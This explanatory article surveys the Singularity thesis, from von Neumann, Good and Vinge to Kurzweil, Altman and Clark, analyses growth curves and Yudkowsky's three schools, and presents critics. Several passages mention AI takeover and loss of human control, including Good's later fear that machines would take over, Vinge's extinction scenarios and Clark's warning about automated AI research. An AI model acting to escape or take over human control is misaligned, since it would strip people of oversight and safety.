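# The Singularity thesis: AI, accelerating technology and the years after 2030

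## Origins of the idea and the concepts it uses

The technological singularity, or "the Singularity", is a hypothetical turning point at which machines more intelligent than people speed up technology so much that present ideas about the future are no longer reliable. The Singularity thesis is the claim that this will happen. Many of its proponents also believe that the Singularity would end disease, poverty and other old problems, and many expect it around 2030. The thesis grew out of remarks and papers by mathematicians in the 1950s and 1960s, and a science-fiction writer named it in the early 1980s.

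### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The first person known to have spoken of a singularity in human history is John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who created game theory and did early work on the theory of computing. He died in February 1957. The following year his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a long obituary, *John von Neumann*, which recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and how it was changing human life. Ulam wrote that this acceleration made humanity seem to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

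That sentence is all that survives of the conversation. It is a paraphrase from memory and includes no date for the singularity and no mention of intelligent machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function takes almost every possible value, instead of approaching one value or going to infinity. One sentence isn't enough to tell whether von Neumann had this technical meaning in mind. Ulam thought von Neumann had a mixed record as a forecaster, because most of his guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were right, but the new calamity he thought extremely likely soon afterwards did not come.

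I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing during the war, brought intelligent machines into the idea. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. After it, "all the problems of science and technology will be handed over to machines", and people would no longer need to work. Good left open whether this would lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, but thought much would depend on giving the machines the aim of serving human beings.

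Later writers quote the version of the idea in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design still better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, human intelligence would fall far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make. Vinge (1993) reproduced the short paragraph containing this argument in *Technological Singularity*. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the year 2000. He expected the first to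 rely on vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess how its successors would work because ultraintelligent machines would design them.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explained why the process should repeat. If people build a machine that is more intelligent than any person, and therefore better at designing machines, it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, the second will be more intelligent than the first. The same reasoning applies to the second machine and to each one after it. Chalmers added that the argument holds only if intelligence can be compared across systems, which some critics deny, and if nothing, such as a war, a lack of motivation or a deliberate ban, stops the machines from using their abilities.

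Even if those conditions are met, the reasoning shows only that the series keeps rising. A series can rise forever and stay under a ceiling, as 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on never reaches 2. The size and speed of the gains would need separate evidence. Good offered a rough argument about the size of the step from ordinary to extraordinary ability. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, then at double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation for the doubled cost in the exchange, which the filmmaker James Barrat quotes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

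Good's famous sentence about the last invention ends with a condition: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out that writers on the subject often leave this out, and he reads the condition as an admission that people would not know how to control the machine unless it told them. Vinge thought Good had not taken the argument to its conclusion, which was that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Good later became more pessimistic. In biographical notes from 1998, which Barrat obtained from a former assistant, Good wrote that he suspected the word "survival" in the paper's opening line should now be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

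Good never used the word "singularity". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and published the idea in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the passage. Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In this comparison, people living before the transition cannot foresee what comes after it, just as an observer outside a black hole cannot see what happens inside. Vinge had met this problem as a novelist. To set a story more than a century ahead, a writer had to put a nuclear war in between, so that progress would be held back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

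Vinge later found von Neumann's obituary and saw that they had both expected technology to bring the world to a state that nobody could know in advance. But von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary technical progress, while Vinge considered the creation of superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he wrote, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". According to Chalmers, the word "singularity" reached a wider public through Vinge's 1993 essay, first given as a talk at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, and through the inventor Ray Kurzweil's popular 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*.

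### Human-level AI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Newer terms have largely replaced Good's "ultraintelligent machine". **Human-level AI** is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. AI companies usually call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. **Superintelligence** is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Chalmers suggests a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A machine slightly better than the best human scientist would fall well short of this, and the argument for an intelligence explosion needs a further step to get from such a machine to superintelligence.

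A machine might think as people do but a million times faster, or it might have thoughts that people cannot have at all. Vinge called the first kind "weakly superhuman" and the second "strong superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight. There is also no agreed scale for measuring a machine's intelligence. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that even people who think intelligence is real and important disagree about what it is. AI researchers instead use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks, and measure the share that a system solves.

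**Recursive self-improvement** means that AI systems repeatedly do part or all of the work of building better AI systems. Researchers use the term for more than a program rewriting its own code in isolation. Ord includes cases in which humans still do almost all the work, and cases in which one AI system helps build an entirely new one. By this definition, the process has already begun in small ways. AI systems have found a more efficient way to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) and have helped write the code for their successors.

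An **intelligence explosion** is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. The two terms are easy to confuse, and much of the argument about the Singularity depends on distinguishing them. Self-improvement might cause an explosion, but it might also only raise the speed of progress by a fixed multiple, or its gains might quickly die out, which is Ord's third possibility.

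### Exponential, super-exponential and singular growth

In mathematics, exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same time. People often use "exponential" to mean "fast", but a savings account that pays one per cent a year also grows exponentially, and it takes about seventy years to double.

In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises without limit and the doubling time shrinks towards zero, so the quantity eventually overtakes any exponential. If the doubling time shrinks only to some minimum and stays there, growth becomes exponential again, at a faster rate than before. Singular growth is the extreme form, in which doubling times shrink so quickly that the quantity would reach infinity at a finite date.

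The table shows three quantities that each take two years to double the first time. The last three columns give the number of years each doubling takes.

| Doublings completed | Size (start = 1) | Exponential: every doubling takes 2 years | Super-exponential but not singular: doublings take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 … years | Singular: doublings take 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 … years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
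| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3.67 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 4.17 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 5.86 | 3.996 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 40 | 7.20 | just under 4 |

If successive doublings take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on, their total time grows without limit, so the quantity is finite on every date. After twenty years it has doubled more than 12,000 times, compared with ten times for exponential growth with a fixed doubling time of two years. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the times add up to four years, and the quantity passes every finite size before the four years are up. These two cases have identical times for the first two doublings and differ by only five months after four, so they are hard to tell apart near the beginning.

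The singular column matches a 1985 thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells. In it, computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems take over the research that keeps it doubling. Once the computers are twice as fast, the AI researchers running on them are too, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and treats it as logically separate from Good's argument, since machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or more intelligent without becoming faster.

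No physical quantity has to follow such a column to its end. Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes capability will really become infinite. Researchers expect the model to stop matching reality before the critical date, when a limit that was negligible at first comes to dominate. They ask only whether the curve fits well over some stretch before it does.

World population provides an example of a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, recounts how Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates of world population in 1960, when the population was doubling about every thirty years. The curve had population doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025, then becoming infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026, a date that has now passed.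 The real figures matched the curve until the 1990s, then fell below it. World population was about 8.3 billion in October 2026, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, adds that the date was tongue-in-cheek, and that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold the population down. The curve's good fit for some three decades after publication was therefore no evidence that population would become infinite.

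### Three senses of "singularity"

In the **mathematical sense**, a singularity is a point where a quantity in an equation becomes infinite or undefined. It is a property of a model, like the four-year limit in the table.

The word can also mean a **limit to prediction**, which is the sense Vinge had in mind. He told the journalist Kevin Kelly that he used the name because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", a remark quoted in Elon University's profile of him. In slides for a talk at a computing conference, Vinge (2005) compared the Singularity to a singularity in mathematics because the rules change profoundly, though nothing need become infinite, and to one in physics because what comes afterwards is harder to know than the results of earlier technological advances.

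Finally, people use "singularity" as a **loose name for rapid change**. A 1989 story quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction explains it as a time when technology changes so fast that people are overwhelmed trying to keep up, and doesn't mention machine intelligence. In another loose use, *The New Yorker* in 2011 described the Singularity as the moment when AI becomes at least as strong as human intelligence, which is closer to human-level AI than to anything Vinge or Good described.

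One of these senses can apply without the other. If a quantity follows a singular curve, anyone who knows the equation can predict it perfectly up to the critical date. Steady exponential growth has no mathematical singularity, but it could still lead to a world that nobody can now foresee. Chalmers prefers to use the word for the intelligence explosion, whether or not anything goes to infinity. In the Singularity thesis, the word refers to a limit to prediction. According to the thesis, present models of the future will fail because intelligence greater than human will be driving the change.

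## What the proponents claim

People tend to discuss the Singularity thesis as one idea, but its proponents make up to six separate claims:

1. Trigger: people will create an intelligence greater than their own.
2. Feedback loop: that intelligence will create still greater intelligence, again and again.
3. General acceleration: technology in every field will then advance much faster than before.
4. Solved problems: the advance will end disease, poverty and other old problems.
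5. Limit to prediction: nobody living before the change can foresee the world after it.
6. Date: the change will come at a stated time, often around 2030.

The definition of the thesis includes three claims, about the trigger, the general acceleration and the limit to prediction. A fourth claim, the feedback loop, is usually used to explain why the acceleration would continue instead of levelling off. Someone could accept all four claims and still expect the result to be a disaster, or decline to predict a date for it.

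Four proponents combine the claims in quite different ways. Vinge wrote his essay in 1993. The inventor Ray Kurzweil set out his version in 2005 in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, and returned to it in 2024 in *The Singularity is Nearer*. Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity* on his blog in June 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and its head of policy, told economists, bankers and officials at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) meeting in Bangkok on October 17, 2026, that the singularity had begun. He posted the text of his lecture in *Import AI 477*, an issue of his newsletter.

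### The trigger and the feedback loop

Vinge argued that the Singularity would follow from the creation of an intelligence greater than human, whether or not it is an AI. It could be a computer, a large network together with its users, a person working through a very close interface with a machine, or a human brain that biologists have improved. He thought that amplifying human intelligence would very likely be easier than building AI, because human evolution has already solved the hardest problems.

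Vinge argued for the feedback loop by analogy. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because they have to try things out in the world. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond animals. He saw "no reason" why they would not also create more intelligent successors, in less time. The analogy makes another jump plausible, but it can't show how large the jump would be, and the slowness of natural selection doesn't measure how hard it is to design a mind.

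Vinge also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants expected computers to match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority conjectured that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, so the computers of the day might have been ten billion times too weak. In that case, people would be unable to automate the design of better hardware, progress in computing would level off in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever "wake up". Vinge thought people would probably see such a period as a golden age, though it would be the end of progress. But he considered the Singularity unavoidable if it is possible, because automation brings such military and economic advantages that a government that banned it would only let someone else achieve it first.

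Kurzweil sees greater-than-human intelligence as continuing an acceleration that began with the origin of life. In *The Six Epochs* he traces it through the evolution of brains to modern technology, and calls it the law of accelerating returns. He expects human brains to become too slow at some point to keep it going, and machine intelligence to take over. In questions and answers about *The Singularity Is Near*, he called human-level AI "just the precursor". The Singularity would come when machines redesigned themselves too quickly for people without enhancements to follow.

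To illustrate the loop, he imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than scientists today and working a thousand times faster. A year would be like a millennium for them, and they would spend part of it making themselves more intelligent. Once they were a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil defines the Singularity as the event in which people connect their brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, multiplying their computing power by millions. He had earlier defined it by the speed of change, though his 2005 book also included the merger of people with machines. He insisted there that the resulting civilisation would remain human even if most of its intelligence were not biological. Vinge had also considered this route, but feared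 that amplifying individuals' intelligence would create "a rather sinister elite".

Altman names no single trigger. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence, so by his account the process began before its supposed cause existed. He also called ChatGPT, in some sense, more powerful than any human who has ever lived, citing the hundreds of millions of people who rely on it every day. That figure measures how widely the system is used, which doesn't show that it is more intelligent than its users.

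Altman said that AI tools help researchers build better AI systems. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI that rewrites its own code without help. He also described two feedback loops outside software. In the first, income from AI pays for more computing infrastructure, which makes AI more valuable. In the second, if people built the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, those robots might run the whole supply chain, from mines to factories, and build more robots, chip plants and data centres.

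In his lecture, Clark defined the singularity as a future in which AI systems speed up science and technology so drastically that people struggle to keep up. This definition doesn't require greater-than-human intelligence. Many AI systems about as good as human scientists might satisfy it, which makes Clark's condition easier to meet than Vinge's. The day before the lecture, however, he told an IMF panel that he works on "literal superintelligence" (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*, Associated Press).

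Some of the evidence in the lecture concerns abilities beyond those of any one person. Physicists had just introduced TheoPhysEval, a set of fifty unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first scored in the high eighties out of a hundred. The physicists then found that several of its apparent mistakes were errors in their own answers, and the score rose to 49 out of 50. The physicist Suvrat Raju knew of no individual who could solve a significant fraction of the problems without AI. Clark took such results as a sign of creativity, which he expects to carry over to AI research. Answering questions set by experts is a narrower skill than running a research programme, so the test is better evidence for his trigger than for the feedback loop.

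Clark does not think AI has reached full recursive self-improvement. Shortly before the lecture, he considered it more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, his earlier estimate, after a test in which an AI model designed experiments more efficiently than human experts. Yet in *Import AI 482*, a later issue, he wrote of "the singularity which has already begun". Vinge's version has a superhuman mind come first and the runaway follow, whereas in Clark's and Altman's the singularity is under way while people still do part of the work of improving AI.

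### Faster technology in every field

All four expect technology in general to speed up. Vinge gave the most extreme account of the pace. He wrote that developments people had placed "a million years" away would likely happen in the following century, and that the change might throw out all human rules "in the blink of an eye". He imagined the world a month or two, or perhaps a day or two, after the event and could compare it only with the rise of humankind.

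In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil estimated that the rate of "paradigm shift", the replacement of one basic technical approach by another, doubles every decade. The twenty-first century would therefore produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the speed of the year 2000, about a thousand times as much as the twentieth century. This total applies the speed reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the speed rises continuously instead, the total is about 15,000 years.

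Kurzweil drew on fifteen lists of key events in the history of life and technology, and found that the gaps between events shrink steadily towards the present. But people know recent history in more detail than ancient history, so they are likely to list more recent events, which could produce the same pattern. Kurzweil replied that lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, show the same trend. Their agreement makes it unlikely that one compiler's tastes produced the trend, but the compilers all worked in the same period and could share the same bias.

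Kurzweil claimed that the percentage growth rate of information technology itself grows exponentially, because cheaper technology attracts more money for research. Such growth would be faster than exponential, but it would not reach infinity in a finite time. He stated in both books that nothing becomes infinite, and that growth would only look infinitely fast to people who had not enhanced their minds.

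Altman gave examples of the pace rather than a rate. He suggested that by 2035 the world might solve high-energy physics one year and begin to colonise space the next. Scientists had told him that AI made them two or three times more productive. He also raised the possibility of researchers doing a decade's work in a year (a tenfold increase in speed) or in a month (a 120-fold increase), but did not claim that either would happen.

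Clark's firmest claim is general acceleration, and he gave the fullest explanation of how it would happen. For half a century the number of researchers has grown while each has produced less, because good ideas are getting harder to find. AI could change the supply of researchers, because a company can copy a trained AI system as often as its computers allow, whereas training a new generation of human specialists takes ten or fifteen years. UNESCO estimates that the world has about 10 million scientists, and Clark asked his audience to imagine each of them directing a hundred virtual ones, a billion in all.

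He then said this would be held up because the world already has too few laboratories, large scientific instruments and people to oversee the work. Many new drug candidates, for example, are of little use if doctors can test only a handful. He therefore urged countries to build scientific equipment and robots now, as he had once urged them to build power plants and data centres. He also cited a model of the economy in which the gross domestic product of the United States reaches 44 trillion dollars by 2030. Anthropic's modellers obtained that figure by assuming that AI will do a broad range of tasks on its own and spread quickly, so the figure is not evidence that those assumptions are true.

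### Solved problems

Vinge and Kurzweil differ most over whether the Singularity would be good for people. Vinge expected a "Posthuman era" in which humans no longer play the central role. He wrote that this era could be "pretty bad". The possibilities he named included human extinction and a world in which human-equivalent minds serve as components of larger machines.

He discussed good outcomes only as "the best we can ask for". People might become their own successors, and might be able to live as long as the universe. Even this troubled him, because a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing might lose all fellow-feeling with the person it had been. He thought people could still influence the outcome by setting the initial conditions, much as a small push can set off an avalanche, but he was unsure which push would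 be right.

Kurzweil wrote in *The Six Epochs* that the Singularity "will allow us to overcome age-old human problems" and that people would live as long as they wanted. He expected these problems to include disease, pollution and poverty. But he also called the coming period "neither utopian nor dystopian", because the same technologies would increase people's power to destroy, for instance by letting terrorists engineer a virus. He opposed giving the technologies up because he thought a ban would drive the work underground, away from the scientists who could develop defences.

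Altman argued that intelligence and energy had long been the two main limits on human progress, and that both would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With these two, he wrote, "(and good governance), we can theoretically have anything else". For this to happen, developers would first have to solve the alignment problem by making sure that AI systems learn and act on what people really want over the long term. The next task would be to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, and to keep any one person, company or country from holding too much of it. He also expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but believed that growing wealth would make new policies possible and that people would find other things to do.

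Clark also attached conditions, promising longer and healthier lives and more energy, food and wealth if countries prepare, and asking for "restraint" in developing the technology. He wanted strict human oversight of AI in biology and warned that careless automation of AI research could lead to a loss of human control. He deliberately focused the lecture on the benefits and said he would write about the risks later. On the panel the day before, Kurtenbach reports, the head of the IMF had compared the AI boom to a Formula 1 race without barriers. Clark replied that it was worse, more like Formula 1 at night in cars that might have no brakes.

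### The limit to prediction

Vinge made the limits of prediction central to his argument, but he thought people could still speculate about the future. He believed the best guesses would come from thinking about minds unlike ours. He suggested that such minds might exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and might copy parts of themselves or merge with one another, so that the idea of a separate self would no longer apply.

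Kurzweil found it "difficult, although not impossible" to see past the Singularity's event horizon, a term borrowed from the boundary of a black hole from which nothing returns. He defended this view by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but physicists can use the laws of thermodynamics to predict the behaviour of the whole gas very reliably. Similarly, he argued, forecasters cannot tell which company or product will succeed, but they can tell how powerful computers in general will be. Even an exact forecast of computing power, however, leaves open what people will do with it. In 2024 he added that the difficulty of seeing past the horizon would be temporary, because people would enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt.

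Altman barely claims that the future is unpredictable. His essay opens with "We are past the event horizon", but then forecasts systems that find novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that work in the physical world in 2027. The 2026 forecast came true. He wrote that in the 2030s people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, and that living through the change would feel "impressive but manageable". He conceded only that the discoveries of the next ten years are hard to imagine.

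Clark called his lecture "Inside the Event Horizon" and quoted Vinge's sentence about discarding old models, but his own concern was whether people will understand what machines discover. Mathematicians already spend time decoding proofs that AI systems produced, and he expects the systems to invent scientific instruments that suit machines better than human minds. He thinks each science will have to choose how much of this people need to understand. In a short story in *Import AI 482*, Clark imagined a treaty that forbids machines to use any invention until people can explain it. By 2033, the best human scientists in the story do nothing but produce explanations. Clark is describing a limit to understanding, which is a weaker claim than Vinge's because people can fail to follow a proof and still foresee its effects.

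### The dates

The four proponents attach dates to different events. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence, which he expected to trigger the Singularity, arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil expected human-level AI by the end of the 2020s and the Singularity itself in 2045, and he kept the 2045 date in *The Singularity is Nearer*. Altman and Clark both say that the process has begun, but neither says when it will be complete.

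| Claim | Vinge, 1993 | Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | Altman, 2025 | Clark, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Essential; AI is one of four routes | The next stage of a much older acceleration; people merge with machines | Superintelligence is close; no single moment | AI that does frontier science is enough |
| Feedback loop | Expects it, by analogy with evolution | Firm: machines redesign themselves ever faster | "Larval" so far; more loops through money and robots | Partial so far; the full loop perhaps possible in 2027 |
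| General acceleration | Firm, and possibly very sudden | Firm: the pace doubles every decade | Firm, but gradual | Firm, and his main claim; laboratories and trials could hold it back |
| Solved problems | No promise; extinction is possible | Promises it, with warnings | Promises it for the 2030s, given alignment and good governance | Possible, given preparation and restraint |
| Limit to prediction | Central | Partial and temporary | Almost absent | Quotes Vinge, but worries more about understanding |
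| Date | 2005–2030, for the trigger | End of the 2020s for human-level AI; 2045 for the Singularity | Already begun | Already begun |

### Yudkowsky's three versions

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that people were mixing up different ideas of the Singularity. He sorted the ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

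| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the recent past | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely |
| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future far stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the future after such minds exist |
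| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent minds can make themselves more intelligent still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process races to superintelligence |

In the strong version of the claim, an intelligence explosion works like a nuclear chain reaction. If every ten improvements lead to eleven more, each round is larger than the last, and the fiftieth is over a hundred times the size of the first. If every ten lead to only nine, the process dies out, and a single initial improvement produces about ten in total, counting itself.

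According to Yudkowsky, the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. He gave the example of someone who predicts the computers of 2099 from Moore's law, the regular shrinking of transistors that makes computers more powerful. If smarter-than-human AI arrives before then, the prediction contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which rules out all forecasts past that point. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because Moore's law is based on chips designed by people, and researchers who think at the speed of transistors should improve chips much faster. The strong event-horizon and explosion claims also conflict with each other, because "the process races to superintelligence" is itself a prediction about what happens after smarter-than-human AI arrives.

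The strong event-horizon claim is the easiest of the three to doubt. Its supporters argue that predicting the moves of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, requires playing chess as well as it does. But a weak player who can't predict any of the moves can still predict who will win.

In his essay, Vinge used the steady improvement of hardware to estimate when superhuman intelligence would arrive, and applied the limit on prediction only to the time after that. The two claims are consistent because they cover different periods. Yudkowsky listed him as the advocate of the event-horizon school, but Vinge's guesses about post-human minds show that he held something closer to the school's core claim than to its strong one.

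Kurzweil extends his curves past the threshold, to 2045 and on to the end of the century, which fits poorly with another of his claims. In *The Six Epochs* he wrote that a machine built like a human brain, even with the circuits of 2004, would think at least a million times faster than a person. If such machines existed by the end of 2029, they would do fifteen million years' worth of thinking by the start of 2045. It is hard to see why they would need that long to reach the Singularity, or why their progress would stay on a curve based on the work of human engineers.

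Kurzweil had already answered that his formula predicts faster and faster self-improvement, and that the acceleration continued smoothly when brains took over from genes and when technology took over from brains. However, his graphs of those transitions run from billions of years down to decades, with each step on the scale a factor of ten, so they would not show a deviation large enough to move the Singularity from 2045 to 2032. His two dates fit together best if something other than the speed of thought, such as experiments or the building of factories, limits the rate of progress between them.

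The same chapter shows the mixing that annoyed Yudkowsky. Kurzweil introduced his argument for a smooth exponential trend with a quotation from the writer Michael Anissimov, who expected recursive self-improvement to cause "a fundamental discontinuity" that he could not begin to predict. Later in the chapter, Kurzweil wrote that, mathematically, there would be no discontinuity.

Altman uses the vocabulary of all three schools: an event horizon, a takeoff, and "one smooth curve". He avoids contradiction mostly by keeping to the core claims. A smooth curve is also compatible with an explosion, since a quantity can rise smoothly all the way to a mathematical singularity. The conflict Yudkowsky described arises only if the old growth rate continues after machines take over the research. Altman accurately says that the curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This improves on Kurzweil,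 who wrote in 2005 that progress was reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth turns explosive. An exponential curve has no such point, because it has the same shape everywhere and the apparent bend depends on the scale of the graph.

Clark's lecture contains a milder form of the conflict. He quoted Vinge's view that the old models must be discarded, then used an economic model to put American output in 2030 at 44 trillion dollars. The two are compatible only if that figure is an illustration, because a model that no longer applies after the singularity can't be used to forecast its results.

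## Weaker claims often mistaken for the Singularity thesis

The Singularity thesis combines a trigger, a general acceleration and a limit to prediction, but many arguments about "the singularity" concern weaker claims. Four of these are easy to mistake for the thesis, though a person can accept them all and still reject it: that computers keep getting faster, that AI will match people at most tasks, that AI is an important general technology like electricity, and that AI speeds up some research by a fixed factor.

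### What each weaker claim leaves out

Computers have been getting faster and cheaper for decades. In 2024 Kurzweil calculated that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, or a doubling every sixteen or seventeen months. But a large gain in one technology need not spread to others at the same rate. Over roughly the same years, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell by a factor of about 33,000, and medicine did not improve nearly as much. For the thesis to hold, someone must also write software that turns the extra computing power into intelligence greater than human, and that intelligence must then speed up everything else.

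Kurzweil addressed software as well as hardware. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he estimated that a working copy of all the brain's regions would need between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He argued separately that scientists would work out how several hundred brain regions operate within about twenty years, and that engineers could build on those principles. Those twenty years have passed, and scientists still have no such account of the brain. Today's AI systems became capable mainly by learning from huge amounts of data, which no one could have predicted from the hardware trend alone.

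The claim that AI will reach human level is stronger, but it also falls short of the thesis. Suppose a company replaces a hundred engineers with a hundred AI systems that work exactly as well and as fast. The company may save money, but its products won't improve any faster. Progress speeds up only if the systems are more numerous, faster or more intelligent than the people they replace, and it keeps speeding up only if they use that advantage to build even better systems. Human-level AI might well lead to this acceleration, because companies can copy software cheaply, but that requires a further argument.

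Electricity changed almost every industry, including the factories that make generators, but people still had to think of better generators. If AI is like electricity, its effects could be very large and still take decades to spread, as those of earlier technologies did. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who calls AI a "normal technology", said in a 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that he thinks his view is correct unless a future discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement, with AI designing better AI.

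Altman's remark that scientists already feel two or three times more productive is an example of the fixed-factor claim. If AI made everyone in a field three times as productive, thirty years of work would take ten, and results that used to double every six years would double every two. Growth would still be exponential, and a forecaster would need to change only the doubling time. The thesis would follow only if the factor kept rising and applied to technology in general.

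Altman's figure is also uncertain because he was repeating what scientists had told him, and people often misjudge their own productivity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who asked whether scientists' wages shouldn't also be two or three times higher if the figure were right. Unchanged pay would not disprove it, though, since wages can lag behind output for years.

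The jump in mathematics has been much larger. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers in October 2026, addressing more than 370 open problems. Mathematicians can check a proof without a laboratory or a clinical trial, so the jump there is weak evidence that other fields will speed up as much.

### Pinker, Dennett and other critics

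In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the Singularity. Its introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, described a strong version of the idea, in which the first computer with greater-than-human intelligence leads to generation after generation of smarter machines, each taking weeks or days instead of decades. But it mostly attacked the hope that people will escape death by copying their minds into computers, and it treated a conscious machine as central to every version of the idea. The thesis requires neither mind copying nor machine consciousness. Good's argument depends on what a machine can do, whether or not it is conscious.

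The psychologist Steven Pinker told the magazine that there was "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity. He argued that imagining a future is no evidence for it, since the domed cities and jet-packs people imagined in his childhood never arrived. He also said that processing power is not "pixie dust" that magically solves problems. He is right about imagination, but Good and Vinge gave an argument, and a list of failed predictions doesn't show which step of it is wrong.

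Pinker's remark about processing power is a good answer to anyone who thinks faster computers are enough. It also counts against Kurzweil's date of 2045, since AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* concludes that the date rests largely on extrapolating hardware. But the remark doesn't address the feedback loop, in which machines contribute better designs as well as speed.

Pinker did discuss recursive self-improvement later, in a passage from his book *Enlightenment Now* that appears in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. He was answering the fear that a superintelligent machine would conquer humanity as humans have conquered animals. He compared this to worrying that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will one day behave like birds of prey. His argument is about what machines would want, but a machine with no desire for power could still speed up technology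 until people could no longer follow it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the Singularity "preposterous" in 2017, and said it distracted people from more pressing problems. His *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015) had defined it as the moment when AI surpasses its creators in intelligence and takes over the world. He thought the real danger was that people would hand authority to machines that don't understand what they are doing. Each step would make sense at the time. If a diagnostic program is more reliable than any doctor, for example, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. But people tend to overestimate how much machines understand, and they lose skills they no longer practise.

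The danger Dennett describes could be real whether or not the thesis is true, so it is not evidence against the thesis. His definition also replaces the acceleration of technology with a takeover. His closest answer to the proponents, quoted by Philosophy Break, was that "the cheerleaders" had understated the size and difficulty of the task by orders of magnitude. Later events can count against this judgement of difficulty. AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which makes greater-than-human intelligence look less remote than it did in 2017.

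Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot handheld computer, addressed the feedback loop in the 2008 report. He accepted that machines might improve themselves but expected the limits of computing to stop them, so the world would "end up in the same place", only a bit faster. How much this objection matters depends on how far away those limits are.

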